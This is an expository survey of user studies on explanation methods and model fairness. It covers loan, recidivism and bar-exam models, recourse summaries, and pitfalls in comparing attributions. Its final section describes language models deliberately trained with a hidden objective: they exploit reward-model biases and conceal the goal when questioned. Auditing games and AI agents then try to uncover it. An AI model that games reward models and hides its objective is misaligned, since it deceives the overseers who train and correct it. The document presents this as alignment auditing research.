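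Fairness ratings depend on what people object to as well as what they notice. About a third of participants thought it was fair to use race to predict crime, or had no strong view. This group didn't rate the raw model as less fair than the corrected one, but they may still have noticed that it used race.

### Gender or university

In the reoffending study, everyone could see race among the features. Real lenders in the United States can't legally consider gender, so any gender bias in their models is likely to be indirect. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues tested whether explanations help people handle both direct and indirect bias in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024).

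The researchers started with about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper. They gave each borrower an invented gender, chosen so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. They also assigned each borrower a university from a list that included several women's colleges. They then trained two logistic regression models, one using gender and the other using university. Both were about 65% accurate.

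The 350 participants each saw ten loan applicants with the model's predictions and decided whether each applicant would repay on time. Some also saw attributions, displayed as bars showing how far each feature had pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late". Participants saw either the applicant's gender or university, never both.

In every set of ten, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. The researchers measured gender parity by dividing the acceptance rate for women by the rate for men:

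$$\text{parity} = \frac{2/5}{3/5} \approx 0.67.$$

A value of 1 means equal rates, and US guidelines treat anything below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. This table shows how adding explanations changed people's answers, with an asterisk for statistically significant effects:

| Measure | Model using gender | Model using university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | −0.89* | +0.11 |
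| Women accepted (percentage points) | −13* | −7* |
| Men accepted (percentage points) | −4 | 0 |
| Gender parity of people's decisions | −0.13* | −0.10* |

Explanations made people much more likely to call the model unfair when it used gender, but made no clear difference when it used university. With both models, explanations led people to turn down more women. People who saw the gender bars were more inclined to follow the model even though they were more critical of it.

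Participants' comments suggest how this happened with the university model. Without explanations, some judged a college by whether they had heard of it. With explanations, they saw a negative bar next to a women's college and took it as a sign of poor quality, which gave them what seemed a legitimate reason to accept a biased prediction. One wrote that an applicant "didn't go to a good college".

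Explanations also raised accuracy by four percentage points with the gender model and two with the university model. But Goyal and colleagues scored the decisions against estimated outcomes that included the gender gap they had added, so anyone who followed the model's bias would tend to look more accurate.

People's decisions were still fairer than the model's own predictions in every condition. The explanations reduced that improvement.

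### Telling people about the proxy

After judging the first ten applicants, every participant read that the model had failed the 0.8 test. Some of those with the university model also saw a chart showing how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others read only that a model can discriminate through a proxy, with the example of a hiring system that used zip codes linked to race. Everyone then judged ten more.

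These are the changes from the first ten applicants to the second ten for the university model:

| What people saw | Fairness rating | Gave gender unfairness as a reason for disagreeing (points) | Gender parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations, told of the bias | −0.21 | +4 | +0.04 |
| No explanations, told of the bias and the link | −0.42* | +16* | +0.06 |
| Explanations, told of the bias | −0.43* | +3 | +0.10* |
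| Explanations, told of the bias and the link | −0.66* | +22* | +0.16* |

Disclosing the link most clearly affected people's reasons for disagreeing with the model. Among those with explanations, the share who said they had disagreed because the model was unfair to one gender rose by 22 points if they knew which colleges were for women, and by 3 points if they didn't. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, judging by the standard errors. The additional changes in the fairness rating and in parity were in the same direction but small enough that they might be due to chance.

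Without the chart, one participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but couldn't tell from the bars whether the prediction was biased. With the chart, people could connect the negative bar to the applicant's gender. Some changed the prediction, while others recognised the bias but still accepted the prediction or gave a neutral answer. A few had trouble remembering which colleges were which.

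With the gender model, telling people about the bias barely changed their fairness ratings, presumably because they had already seen it in the bars. Participants who saw explanations did accept 8 percentage points more women after being told, but one participant reasoned that if the AI was discriminating, it probably had a good reason. Similarly, some people in the house-price study found the bias and kept trusting the model.

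Every participant received some kind of disclosure, so no comparison group showed how much decisions would have changed through practice alone. The disclosures also did little more than undo the harm from the explanations. People who had both didn't make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither.

To write the disclosure, the researchers had to know the applicants' genders, the model's acceptance rates and the link between college and gender, so this remedy only works for a bias that someone has already found.

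### Objecting to gendered words

Objecting to a model's visible use of gender may not help people find its mistakes. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), participants read short biographies and decided, with help from a model's recommendations, whether each person was a professor or a teacher.

The researchers built two models that gave identical recommendations, and their mistakes followed the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women. One model used gendered words, and the other used words relevant to the job. For each model, one group of participants saw the recommendations with the most important words highlighted by LIME. A control group saw the recommendations without explanations.

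People rated the model as less fair when the highlighted words were gendered, and they overrode its recommendations more often. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports an increase of 4.5 percentage points. But they were no better at overriding the wrong recommendations while keeping the right ones, and all three groups were about equally accurate.

The extra overrides did change who the mistakes affected. Suppose the model labels ten women as teachers, and five of them are really professors. Someone who distrusts the model and relabels four of the ten, chosen at random, as professors will on average correct two mistakes and make two new ones. Accuracy stays the same, but fewer women professors are mislabeled as teachers.

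This is roughly what happened with the gendered words, and it narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women. With the job-related words, people accepted more of the stereotyped recommendations and the gap widened. The recommendations were identical, so the job-related words made the model look fairer without making its results any fairer.

Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that perceived fairness is a useful guide only if people should override a model just because it uses sensitive features. A model that uses such features can still have fair outcomes.

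### Six displays of the same loan model

Those studies changed what the explanation revealed about the model. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, also looked at how much the explanation's appearance matters. They ran 11 surveys with 818 people in total, most of whom had little or no machine learning experience.

The main model learned from the Adult census data and recommended whether to give someone a loan. It used age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. In the test data, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. It also approved 27% of people over the median age of 37 and 5.4% of those under it.

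Each participant saw seven scenarios. Three showed a man, three showed a woman, and the remaining one showed a man and a woman side by side. These two matched on every feature except sex, but only one of them got the loan.

The first six surveys, with 438 people, each used a different display. All six displays used the same ranking of features, and those that showed attributions used the same ones. The "LIME" display therefore had LIME's layout but not its usual numbers, and the surveys compare ways of presenting an explanation more than ways of calculating one.

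| Display | What it looks like | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars for each feature, with the model's probabilities and a table of values | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Steps leading from the base value to the prediction | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | One long bar, with features pushing from both sides | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | A coloured table of attributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
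| Ceteris-paribus profiles | A chart for each feature, showing how the prediction changes with its value | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | A rule that keeps the prediction the same | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The comprehension score counted correct answers about the model's decision, the most important feature and the direction of each feature's effect. The four displays at the top of the table give the direction and size of each effect. People have to infer both from the other two, which partly explains the low scores of those two displays. Ceteris-paribus profiles are also at a disadvantage on the question about the most important feature, because they aren't designed to show it.

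Participants' impressions of how well they understood the model were only a rough guide to their scores, with a correlation of 0.33.

The perceived-bias score came from four yes-or-no questions in each scenario about whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, used every feature it should, avoided unnecessary ones and was fair. A participant could score highly by pointing out that the model ignored credit history. Participants didn't have to say which group the model favoured, so the score measures how suspicious they were of the model rather than whether they detected its bias.

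### Why better comprehension went with less trust

People who understood the explanations better tended to trust the model less, with a modest correlation of −0.28. Kaufman and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether perceived bias accounted for this. The analysis splits the link between comprehension and trust into a part that passes through perceived bias and a part that doesn't:

$$\text{bias} = a \cdot \text{comprehension} + \text{constant}$$

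$$\text{trust} = b \cdot \text{bias} + c \cdot \text{comprehension} + \text{constant}$$

The estimates were $a = 0.27$, $b = -2.35$ and $c = 0.05$. Someone who scores 10 points higher on comprehension would be expected to score 2.7 points higher on perceived bias, which goes with 6.3 points less trust. Among people who perceived the same amount of bias, scoring 10 points higher on comprehension goes with only 0.5 points more trust, a difference that could easily be chance.

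This fits the idea that understanding a biased model makes people suspicious and that suspicion lowers trust. But every score came from the same survey, so low trust could also cause the suspicion. Someone who dislikes automated lending might distrust the model from the start and therefore call it unfair.

To separate these possibilities, the researchers ran three controlled experiments. Each compared two surveys that differed mainly in one respect.

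In the first, they added each feature's contribution, as a number, to the ceteris-paribus profiles, which appeared when people moved the mouse over a chart. In the second, they kept the display the same and replaced the biased model with a fairer one, trained to approve similar shares of men and women, and of older and younger people. Its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 81.4% for the original.

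In the third, everyone saw the original model. One group's display had extra charts for each feature, while the other's was simpler and had no axes. The researchers expected the extra charts to make the bias less noticeable.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 means that a random person from the higher-scoring group has about a 56% chance of scoring above a random person from the other group.

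| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers to the profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Using the fairer model | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using the more complex display | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

All of these results went in the predicted direction. The third is the most worrying because it suggests that a designer can increase people's trust in a biased model by changing only the display.

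The evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-values imply. Kaufman and colleagues report p < 0.001 for every effect on perceived bias and trust. With about 75 people in each survey, an effect of 0.2 would normally have a p-value of about 0.2. The most likely explanation is that they counted each person's answers to the seven scenarios as separate observations, which exaggerates the amount of independent evidence.

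By the same rough calculation, the numbers still have a very clear effect on comprehension, and the fairer model still significantly raises trust and lowers perceived bias. The effects of display design on perceived bias and trust would no longer be significant, though they may be real and would need a larger study to confirm.

Self-interest was much more strongly associated with trust than any of these changes were. People trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan, or when they thought it would be right to refuse them. Together, these two beliefs were associated with a difference in trust of 1.26 standard deviations, and with seeing less bias.

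None of the displays combined explanations from different applicants, so the study didn't test whether an overview interface would have done better than single explanations. Participants had to work out how the model behaved overall by remembering how sex had affected each prediction and comparing the men with the women. The matched pair made this easier, but an auditor who looks at a handful of real applicants won't usually come across one. The two approval rates, 24% and 1.4%, would have shown the disparity immediately, without any attributions.

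### Mistaking a label for the bias

Some participants also called the fairer loan model discriminatory because they could see sex and age among its inputs. All 19 non-binary participants in the surveys thought the model they saw was discriminatory, whether it was the biased or the fairer one. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the word "sex" may have primed people to expect bias. If so, some participants who correctly called the original model biased may have been reacting to the same word.

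An explicit warning can mislead people in the same way. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, asked people to choose between pairs of investment models after seeing each model's past returns for men and for women. In one pair, the fair model returned 50% to both, and the biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women, for a higher average of 60%.

In the main experiment, with 1,326 participants, people chose the fair model more often when they read the returns as text than when they saw them in a bar chart. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that written numbers make it easier to work out the difference between two values, while a bar chart draws attention to the tallest bar.

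In a later experiment, Gaba and colleagues labelled one of the models as biased. People became less likely to choose that model, even when it was the fairer of the two. The label influenced their choices more than the returns for men and women, which they could check.

### Accurate information that doesn't help

The loan displays at least showed how the model used its features. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested the effect of displays that give people plenty of information but leave this out. "Trust junk" means material that makes a model look trustworthy without helping anyone judge it.

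The model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States. Its only rule was to predict that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. On data about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, it was 93.7% accurate.

Since 94.8% of the candidates passed, a model that passed everyone would have been 1.1 points more accurate than the rule. The rule gains one right answer over that model each time it correctly fails someone, and loses one each time it wrongly fails someone. Its lower accuracy therefore means that most of the Black men it failed had passed the exam.

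For example, suppose 948 of 1,000 candidates pass, and 21 of the candidates are Black men, of whom 16 pass and 5 fail. The rule is right about the 5 Black men who fail and the 932 other candidates who pass. That makes it correct for 937 of the 1,000 candidates, or 93.7%, even though it wrongly fails 16 of the 21 Black men.

The researchers divided 83 people into three groups. The baseline group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about the computer scientists who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third group saw all of that, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates. Everyone reviewed eight candidates and decided whether each would pass.

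| Measure | Third group | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% in the other two groups |
| Wrongly followed the model | 89.3% | 75.3% in the other two groups |
| Trust score | 25.3 | 16.8 in the baseline group |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 in the other two groups |

The extra information was accurate, but it helped hide the rule. The charts covered every feature in the data, including grades and class rank, which suggested that the model used them all. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so if a Black man had passed, nobody could see from his profile that the model would have failed him. The third group received the charts and the profiles together, so the study can't show which did more to raise trust.

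On a scale from 1 to 7, the baseline group rated the model's fairness across races 3.9, and the other two groups rated it 4.8. The groups did not differ significantly on questions about gender bias, bias in general or ethics, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In the baseline group, 12 of the 28 people wrote that there might be a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. But only three of all 83 participants, one in each group, partly identified what the model used, and nobody gave the full rule. Two of the three named race and family income. Counting any mention of race or gender as bias detection would have given the baseline group a success rate of over 40%.

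People saw only eight predictions, one at a time, so they had little evidence. A table of the model's predictions by race and gender would have made the rule obvious.

Correll and colleagues deliberately left feature importance out of all three displays, so their dashboard results don't apply directly to aggregated explanations. A bar chart of averaged SHAP attributions would have shown only two bars for this model, one for race and one for gender. The chart would have corrected the impression that grades mattered, but readers would still have had to work out that the model failed only people who were both Black and male.

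## Comparing two or more models through their explanations

Participants in the lending and exam studies judged one model at a time. Someone deciding which model to deploy has to compare several, as people did in the newsgroup and house-price tests.

### Ranking three text classifiers by bias

*NOMATTERXAI* (Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, 2024) asked people to use alterfactual explanations to judge which of two classifiers was less biased. An alterfactual shows a change to the input that doesn't affect the prediction. To create one, a program replaces a text's less important words with their opposites, such as "incoherent" with "coherent". It keeps a replacement only if the predicted category stays the same, the model's confidence changes by at most 5%, and an automatic measure rates the two texts as similar.

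For the user study, they changed only the gender words in 500 online comments. A more biased model changes its output more often when the genders change, so the program finds fewer alterfactuals. Participants read one sentence about each model, stating what percentage of its decisions stayed the same. They didn't see the altered comments.

The three models had measured gender biases of 17.1%, 5.5% and 0.7%. Of 149 crowd workers, the researchers dropped 29 who answered too quickly or failed an attention check. They report t-tests against random guessing but not how many people were right. The counts can be worked out, because for $n$ people of whom a share $p$ answer correctly,

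$$t = \frac{(p - 0.5)\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

| Models compared | Gap in bias (points) | Reported t | Correct answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% and 0.7% | 16.4 | 2.01 | 29 of 45 (64%) |
| 17.1% and 5.5% | 11.6 | 2.94 | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| 5.5% and 0.7% | 4.8 | 8.075 | 35 of 39 (90%) |

All three groups did better than guessing, but people did worst on the pair with the largest gap. A difference as large as the one between 64% and 90% would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The wording may partly explain the worst result, since a sentence that begins "No matter what we changed" and ends with "1.8% of the time" is easy to misread.

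The attention check asked whether a system is biased if it gives the same output for a man and a woman. Workers needed the same knowledge to answer the main question, so the check removed those most likely to answer that question wrong. Because the study had no control condition, it mainly shows that most of the remaining workers could tell which of two percentages was better.

### Summaries of many counterfactuals

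Other researchers have aggregated counterfactuals, which show changes to an input that would alter the prediction. When a model has rejected someone, a change that would get them accepted is called recourse. A model has a recourse bias if one group generally needs bigger changes than another.

*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), which summarizes recourse, the changes that would reverse a model's decision, as a short list of rules for each group. One rule might be that unemployed defendants of a certain race need a job and a property. AReS looks for rules that change the model's decision, apply to many of the people it refused, and require only a few easy changes.

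In their user study, participants saw a bail model and said whether it was biased against a racial group and, if so, how. Some saw rules from AReS. Others saw recourse calculated from LIME explanations and averaged within each racial group. The researchers later repeated the study with 36 more people and two other biased models. These counts follow from the percentages they report:

| Model | Display | Said it was biased | Described the bias correctly |
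|---|---|---|---|
| Set of rules | AReS | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Set of rules | Averaged recourse | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Neural network | AReS | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Neural network | Averaged recourse | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Logistic regression | AReS | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Logistic regression | Averaged recourse | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The first model gave AReS a large advantage because the researchers had written it in the same rule format that AReS uses. Non-white defendants needed two changes and white defendants needed one, and AReS recovered these rules exactly. The averaged recourse was wrong, so people who saw it had little chance of finding the bias. On the other two models, which are a fairer test, AReS still helped people describe the bias better, but with nine people in each group, the differences could be due to chance.

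Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, argue that fixed rules can make a fair model look biased. Two groups may need equally large changes, but if the search finds the cheapest change for one group and misses it for the other, the second group will seem worse off. A real bias can disappear in the same way. GLOBE-CE gives each group a direction of change, $\delta$, and works out how far each person has to move along it:

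$$x' = x + k\,\delta$$

Here $x$ is the person's data, $x'$ is the altered version that the model accepts, and $k$ is the smallest multiple that works for that person. We can then compare the spread of costs between groups.

They tested both methods on 24 people with a background in machine learning and analysed 16 responses, eight for each method. The first model had a harsher rule for women, who needed three changes to satisfy it, than for men, who needed two. But 90% of the rejected women already satisfied the rule and lacked only healthcare, which took one change, while 90% of the rejected men had healthcare but needed the two changes. If the remaining women needed only the three changes and the remaining men needed only healthcare, women needed 1.2 changes on average (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) and men needed 1.9 (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1), so the recourse bias was against men.

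Seven of the eight AReS users said there was a recourse bias, but none described it correctly, because the rules didn't show how many people each one applied to. GLOBE-CE did show this, and seven of its eight users described the bias correctly. On a second model, four of eight GLOBE-CE users described the bias correctly, and no AReS users did.

Each research team tested its own method on models it had chosen, and found that its method performed best. Neither study included an unbiased model, so the descriptions are better evidence than the yes-or-no answers.

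### Equal averages, different models

Counts matter just as much when the explanations are attributions. Suppose two models score 1,000 people on the risk of missing a loan payment. In model A, a feature has a LIME weight of 0.05 for everyone. In model B, it has a weight of 0.5 for 100 people and 0 for the other 900. The average weight is 0.05 in both models, but in B it comes entirely from one group of 100 people.

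| Summary of the feature's weights | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute weight | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| SP-LIME's importance score | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Average over non-zero weights | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| People with a non-zero weight | 1,000 | 100 |
| Largest weight | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 95th percentile minus 5th | 0 | 0.50 |

A bar chart of averages would show two identical bars, but a histogram would show the difference, with one bar for A and two widely separated bars for B. Reading a few explanations might miss it, because six chosen at random from B have a 53% chance of all showing zero. The gap between percentiles also shows the difference here, but it would miss a group that made up less than 5% of the people.

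None of these summaries shows who the 100 people are. To find out, an analyst has to average the weights separately for each sex, age band or neighbourhood, or look up the people in the second bar.

The equal averages mean that both models refuse the same number of extra people, if each refuses anyone with a score above 0.5 and the scores without this feature are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Model A raises 50 of the 1,000 people over the limit, those who scored between 0.45 and 0.5. Model B raises 50 of the 100 people in the group over the limit, those who scored below 0.5, so all of its extra refusals are in that one group.

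Subtracting the explanations person by person, then averaging the absolute values, also reveals the difference. The weights differ by 0.45 for each of the 100 people and by 0.05 for each of the others. The mean absolute difference is therefore 0.09, whereas subtracting one average from the other gives zero.

In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) use this kind of subtraction to explain what changes when developers update a model. They obtain each attribution by replacing a feature with a typical value and recording how far the score falls. They compared 45 pairs of model versions on three small datasets. Changes that should make no difference, such as a new search algorithm in a nearest-neighbour model, left the attributions the same. With larger changes, the attributions often changed most for the instances whose scores changed most, with a correlation of up to 0.998.

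That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If $\Delta f(x)$ is the change in the score for instance $x$, and $x_{-j}$ is the same instance with feature $j$ replaced, then the change in the feature's attribution is

$$\Delta\phi_j(x) = \Delta f(x) - \Delta f(x_{-j}).$$

Every attribution's change includes the change in the score, so the two will tend to rise and fall together even if the method identifies the wrong feature. Hemmat and Fatemi didn't make a known change to what a model relied on, so they couldn't check whether the method identified the change correctly.

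### What has to match

Comparing two models' attributions is only fair if they are computed on the same instances. If the sample for model B contained 200 people from the affected group instead of 100, the feature's average weight would double to 0.10, even though the model had not changed.

The explainer's settings, such as LIME's kernel width, have to match too. Suppose a model's score jumps when income passes a threshold. For someone well below the threshold, a narrow width may give income no weight, while a width large enough to reach the jump gives income a large weight. Two analysts who used different widths could report a difference between two copies of the same model.

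SHAP is equally sensitive to its reference data. Consider a linear model that adds 0.01 to the score for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant who earns $40,000. Income's attribution is +0.10 if the average income in the reference data is $30,000, but −0.10 if the average is $50,000.

The explanations being compared must also use the same output scale. Some software explains probabilities, and some explains log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. If a feature raises a probability from 50% to 73%, it adds 0.23 on the first scale and 1 on the second, so a model explained in log-odds would seem to rely on the feature about four times as much. Both explanations must also refer to the same outcome, because a feature's contribution to approval has the opposite sign when the outcome is refusal.

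Dividing each attribution by the total for its model puts the models on a common scale but can create a false alarm. If a model's output hardly varies, a feature that moves it by 0.01 could account for half the total.

The two models also need the same features, since a duplicated column can make a feature look less important. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, recommends checking that the outputs and features match before interpreting a disagreement between the explanations.

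### Estimating the noise

The explanations of two models may differ no more than explanations from two runs of the same method on one model. LIME and some versions of SHAP use random samples, so an analyst should explain each model several times and see how much the summary varies. This check is enough for choosing between two finished models.

A claim about types of model, such as that random forests rely on sex more than logistic regressions do, also requires retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. It proposes a test for whether one feature really matters more than another. The analyst trains $M$ models with different random seeds, at least five, and calculates

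$$Z = \frac{\bar\Delta}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap between the two features' importance and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gap. If five models give gaps of 0.02, −0.01, 0.03, −0.02 and 0.01, $Z$ is about 0.65, far below the cut-off of 1.96. The same calculation works for the gap between two types of model on one feature. With only five models, the cut-off should really be about 2.8, because five gaps give only a rough estimate of the noise.

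Retraining can't always produce a clear ranking of features, because strongly correlated features can swap places from one model to the next. When they do, a single ranking for all the models must either tie those features or be wrong for some of the models. Averaging over at least 25 models makes reversals rare, but the result describes the average model, not the one a company deploys.

### Explainers that disagree

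Even with matching settings, the result can depend on the explanation method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. All but one said the values from different methods aren't directly comparable. They looked instead at whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their direction.

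The researchers turned these criteria into six measures and used them to compare six methods. One measure is the share of features that two top-$k$ lists have in common. They used $k = 5$ for a model that predicts reoffending from only seven features. Any two lists of five must then share at least three features, and random lists would share 3.6 on average, so high agreement on this measure means little for that model.

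The stricter measures are more informative. For a news article classifier, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same patches, while two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. When comparing two models, it is safer to run several explainers on both. If all of them show that model B relies more on sex than model A does, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one method, although the methods could share a fault.

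Some of this disagreement is expected because LIME and SHAP measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline and treat missing features the same way.

### Same predictions, different attributions

Explanations can also differ between models when the explanation method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used SHAP to compare models that made the same yes-or-no predictions. Across 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets, the rank correlation between the attributions was below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. Attributions usually agreed between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In one example, both types rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason was earlier convictions for one and age for the other.

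This is partly because a linear model can't represent an interaction. If education raises income only for people with experience, a tree-based model can learn this directly, but a linear model has to approximate it by giving separate weights to education, experience and anything related to them.

Both explanations can be correct, because two models can make the same decisions with different probabilities and behave differently on inputs outside the dataset. A difference in attributions may therefore have affected no one so far but still matter for future applicants.

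### What an attribution cannot reveal

Two models can also have identical attributions but respond in opposite ways to the same change in input. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, for any model that sums a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

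The idea is easiest to see with one feature, where completeness fixes the attribution:

$$\phi(x) = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

Suppose two models use only income. Both give an applicant a score of 0.6 and have an average score of 0.4, so income's attribution is 0.2 in both. Yet one model's score could rise with income near this applicant while the other's falls, because the attribution here depends only on the applicant's score and the average over everyone.

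The theorem covers any rule that uses only the attributions to choose between two possible local behaviours, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls". If the rule is correct with worst-case probability $s$ when the first behaviour holds and $t$ when the second holds, then $s + t \le 1$, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The result requires that the feature can vary around the instance and that some of the reference data lie outside the range in question. The possible models must also be varied enough to combine any given behaviour near the instance with different behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks usually meet this last condition, but the theorem doesn't apply if the analyst knows that the model is linear. The proof also doesn't cover LIME.

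It also concerns the explanation of a single instance. With one feature, attributions for many closely spaced incomes would trace the whole curve, since each attribution equals the score minus the same constant. A plot of a full column can therefore show what one row can't, although averaging the column loses that information. With several features and gaps in the data, even the full column can mislead, as the ring counterexample showed.

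Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on eight real datasets. They checked whether attributions could show if a model's output was sensitive to a feature, and which way to change the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

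### Testing the models directly

The usual reply to these results is that explanations only need to suggest what to check. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. Rawal and Lakkaraju recommend AReS as a guide to what needs deeper analysis, not as proof of unfairness.

If an explanation suggests that one loan model treats women worse, the simplest check is to compare both models' approval rates for men and women. This also catches bias that works through a proxy for gender. But the rates don't show which feature is responsible, or whether the groups differ in ways that justify the gap.

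An analyst can test whether each model's decisions depend directly on sex by switching each applicant's recorded sex and counting how many decisions change, as Dodge and colleagues did with race. NoMatterXAI's percentages come from much the same test. The test does not detect use of a proxy, and some altered applicants may be unrealistic.

A feature with many possible values takes more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many random ones are enough. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the analyst wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. For a single feature, the chance of detecting this with $n$ queries is

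$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n = 1 - 0.6^n,$$

which passes 90% after five queries. For ten features that may act together, such as the pixels of a watermark, it takes about 20,000. That is affordable for most models, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

An analyst can also look at the people about whom the two models disagree. If models A and B in the loan example are otherwise identical, they disagree about 90 people. Of these, 45 are among the 100 people that B singles out and 45 are among the other 900, so the disagreement rate is 45% in the group and 5% outside it. This check doesn't require an explainer or a record of who repaid, but it can't reveal a flaw that both models share.

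## Language models with a planted objective

A loan model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a score, which limits where an investigator has to look for bias. A language model can take any text as input and produce any text in reply. Its flaw could be false claims about baking or a bias toward one country's foreign policy, and it may appear only in conversations the investigator doesn't think to start.

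Researchers hold auditing games to study how well people can find such flaws. One team trains a flaw into a model, and other teams investigate the model without knowing what the flaw is. Safety researchers call a model built this way a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training in place of human judges, and it can have biases that those judges don't share.

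*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applied the same three stages to another model. The first stage trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as favouring answers that recommend a film or encourage people to vote. The second rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases, and the third trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

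To check that the model had learned the objective, both teams left five biases out of the second stage. A model should show these five if it has learned the general objective, but not if it has only picked up dozens of separate habits. In the replication, the second stage also made the model exploit the five held-out biases more often. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well, which shows that a model can do badly on this test.

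In the game, four teams tried to uncover the original model's hidden goal, and three succeeded. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This suggests that access matters, but if one team was going to fail for some other reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access. All the teams investigated the same flawed model, so the game couldn't show how often they would wrongly report a hidden goal in a sound one.

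### Adding up evidence from many texts

One tool that helped the teams was a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers work out what each feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

A feature that is active in one text may have nothing to do with how the model usually behaves. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore added up each feature's activation over all the prompts in one of their training sets:

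$$A_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_k(x_i)$$

Here $a_k(x_i)$ is the activation of feature $k$ for prompt $x_i$, measured at the marker that opens the model's reply. The formula gives a column total, like those behind a SHAP bar chart. But an activation shows only that a feature is present, whereas an attribution estimates its effect on the output.

The researchers looked at the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active where the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding needless decimal places to a number. It was also active on the invented documents, which suggests the model had linked these behaviors to what it had learned about reward models.

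An auditor might not have worked this out. In the unaltered model, the same feature was mainly active on texts about chemistry and technology, so a label based on those texts would have been little help. Summing also gives high scores to features that are active in almost every answer, much as SP-LIME gives high importance scores to words like "the". Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run a game with their model, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

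In the 2025 study, Marks and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the invented documents, which probably made it more likely to have a feature for the planted objective.

### Replaying the game with AI agents

People can't play the same game twice because they already know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools solved the 2025 game in 13% of runs. It often settled on an early hypothesis and stopped considering others. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

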